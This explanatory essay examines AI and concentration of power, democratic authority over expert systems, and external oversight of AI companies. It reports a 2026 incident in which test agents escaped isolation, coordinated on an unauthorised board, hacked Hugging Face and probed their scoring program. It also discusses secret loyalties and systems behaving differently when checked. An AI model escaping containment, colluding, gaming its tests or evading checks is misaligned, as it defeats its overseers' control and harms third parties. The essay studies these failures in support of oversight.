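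Ord also gives reasons to expect less concentration. If most of the cost of AI comes from answering questions, large firms lose some of the advantage of spreading a huge training bill over many customers, which may make it easier for smaller firms to compete. Long searches can run in several data centres at once, whereas training benefits greatly from having all the chips in one place. Spreading out the computers would make it harder for one firm to dominate, but also harder for governments to know who is running what.

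### Fewer people who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power has traditionally needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse, strike or tell a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing their work. They worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful abilities.

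In AI research, each piece of work already has fewer people supervising it. Staff at Anthropic read only a tiny share of the transcripts from its roughly 30,000 agents. A human workforce of that size would include thousands of people who might notice and report something wrong.

AI systems can also be trained to refuse many harmful requests, and developers do this. This replaces some of the lost check, but the company that trains a model decides what it will refuse and could change that. Outsiders would find it especially hard to detect a secret loyalty trained into a model.

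The argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet taken over a country this way. A would-be ruler would still need people to guard buildings, repair power stations and run chip factories. Replacing skilled staff could make decisions worse, since people working with AI tend to outperform either alone when the people are better at the task than the AI. The ruler would also have to trust the AI systems with the power being seized.

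### From solving better to deciding

Even if a company's system solves problems better than anyone else, that alone doesn't give the system or the company the right to decide what to do. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks of any would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know which treatment is best, but the right to carry it out comes mainly from the patient's consent.

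Estlund accepts that political decisions can be good or bad, and that some people can tell better than others. But he argues that power over people needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept, leaving out the crazy and the vicious, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006), he pointed out that if being right were enough, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else provided Catholicism was true.

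Accuracy still matters on his account. A coin toss treats everyone equally, but nobody would accept it as a replacement for elections. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is reasonably accurate and people with different views can accept it. A more accurate method would not have the same authority if many people had good reason to distrust it.

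Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes a reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force anyone to follow a diet. But voters have power over one another, and he argues that ignorance or incompetence is a good reason not to give someone that power. His argument avoids the fallacy because it only gives reasons to withhold power, so it cannot show that a machine or its owner should take over. It might also count against giving power to a company that could not control its own agents.

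In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects that giving experts more say need not mean rule by a tiny elite. For example, judges' votes could count for more on criminal justice, and teachers' votes for more on schools. His own reason for rejecting the step from expertise to authority is that the way a group decides can change its options. Suppose an expert system picks the best of three policies worth 5, 6 and 7. An assembly that knows more about local needs comes up with policies worth 6, 8 and 9, and mistakenly picks the one worth 8, which is still better than the expert system's 7.

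Expertise may sometimes be enough to give someone authority. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, gives the example of choosing which side of the road to drive on. Drivers already have a reason to coordinate, and an instruction from someone who understands the problem gives them a way to do it, so they ought to obey. An AI system that directed air traffic could have authority of this kind. Peter argues that reliable expertise soon runs out on abortion or social services, and that authority there has to come from procedures through which people hold one another accountable.

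Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adds that experts have authority over people only if those people can reliably tell who the experts are. Otherwise, choosing whom to obey is as hard as solving the original problem. In the experiments on fake hotel reviews, people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave, which suggests that recognizing an expert can be difficult. The researchers could tell that the AI was more reliable only because they had the correct answers to check it against.

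Companies face a further problem, because the better solver is the system, while the party claiming authority is the company that owns it. A company can own an excellent system without knowing what is good for other people. It doesn't need political authority to choose a mathematical problem for its own computers, so Estlund's objection has little force there. The objection matters when the results bind or endanger people who never agreed to the search.

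### When a weaker solver can stay in charge

Legislatures direct central banks, and patients hire surgeons, without being able to do the work themselves. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), such delegation works because the weaker side can monitor the stronger one, judge its performance and take the power back.

Monitoring is possible partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A person looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 might have to try dividing by 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Lean makes long proofs similarly easy to check.

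Other claims are as hard to check as to discover. Anyone can confirm that a delivery route is 500 kilometres long by adding up its distances, but to confirm that no shorter route exists, a person may need to search the other routes or find a clever proof that rules them out. Plans for an economy or a war are harder still to check, because the result may take years to appear and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different plan.

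A good record can replace some of these checks, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no failures. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass this test about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 checks without a failure. Even that would not be enough if the system could detect which decisions people were going to check and behaved differently on the rest.

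Rost asks what would happen if a system far more capable than people held limited political authority. He tests this arrangement against six conditions, such as whether people can hold the system accountable and shut it down, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting the system's powers and helping the arrangement survive shocks. The other two look harder to fix. People might be unable to understand the reasons for the system's decisions, and they would have no effective way to contest its power even if it never abused that power.

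He also argues that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together. If nobody can tell whether a decision was good, a court can't review it properly, voters can't judge it, and a legislature can't know when to end the arrangement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that although people could in theory reject a superintelligent system's advice, few would feel qualified to do so, and deference could become automatic.

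Current AI systems are not that far ahead of people on every task, and proof checkers such as Lean can verify a result without people having to follow the machine's reasoning. The practical question for now is whether people keep enough control to notice a problem and stop it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of what several of its models did during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

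The agents were supposed to work separately, as in parallel sampling, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* takes these figures from METR's report. METR concluded that the agents, which were meant to be solving problems, were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

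OpenAI set the goal and supplied the computers, but it did not learn what the agents were doing in time to stop them. According to its technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

Using more agents also makes a rare failure more likely, because the coverage formula applies to mistakes as well as solutions. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting something like this, the chance that at least one did would be 70%. If agents can talk to each other, one of them can recruit the rest.

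Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the behaviour of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out. noze adds that METR took no payment and that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Spoofing is a serious problem for any company that relies on transcripts to supervise its agents.

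The breach happened in a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so it does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to look for the causes by rerunning the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

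### Evaluators inside the companies

After the breach, support grew quickly for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. The arrangements since then differ in what evaluators can see and publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's.

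| Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with access like an employee's, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories set in advance |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Anthropic must approve |
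| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, which makes it harder for the company to use confidentiality to hide bad news. OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. He also reports that Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

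These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports.

Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can choose its evaluators.

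Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company. Nonprofits could use their own funds, but they would then depend on donors.

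Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three staff in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

### The accord, state laws and calls to slow down

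Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to similar checks in the White House accord of 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to test the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the agreement as one page long and voluntary. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality.

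CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the companies promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The board committees should meet, and minimum internal standards should be in place, by 31 January 2027. It is therefore too early to judge the results.

A law can bind companies that would not take part voluntarily. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Requiring independent audits by law would go further, because outsiders would check whether companies follow their plans. Lawmakers could also set the auditors' access and pay instead of leaving both to negotiation.

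Laws that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation miss smaller models that can make up the difference by searching more. Ord's rough rule is that multiplying test-time compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five. A model trained with 10^24 operations, below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it were given 10,000 times the usual computation per answer. In practice, the gains from search level off, which limits this effect, but lawmakers who want to regulate large searches would still have to look at how people use a model as well as how a company trained it.

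Amodei wants companies to develop advanced models more slowly as well. Donald Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and does not want to hold back an industry that is driving the economy. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Leaving the decision to each company avoids delaying safe systems, but it depends on companies recognising danger in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

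Most of these remedies concern whether companies control their models. Apollo, for example, will look for signs that OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. A model that obeyed its developer perfectly would pass that test even if the developer used it to gain power over everyone else. To address that danger, evaluators would also have to examine who inside a company can start a very large search, for what purposes, and who can stop it. A slowdown would give them more time, but it would leave the same companies in charge of the computers.
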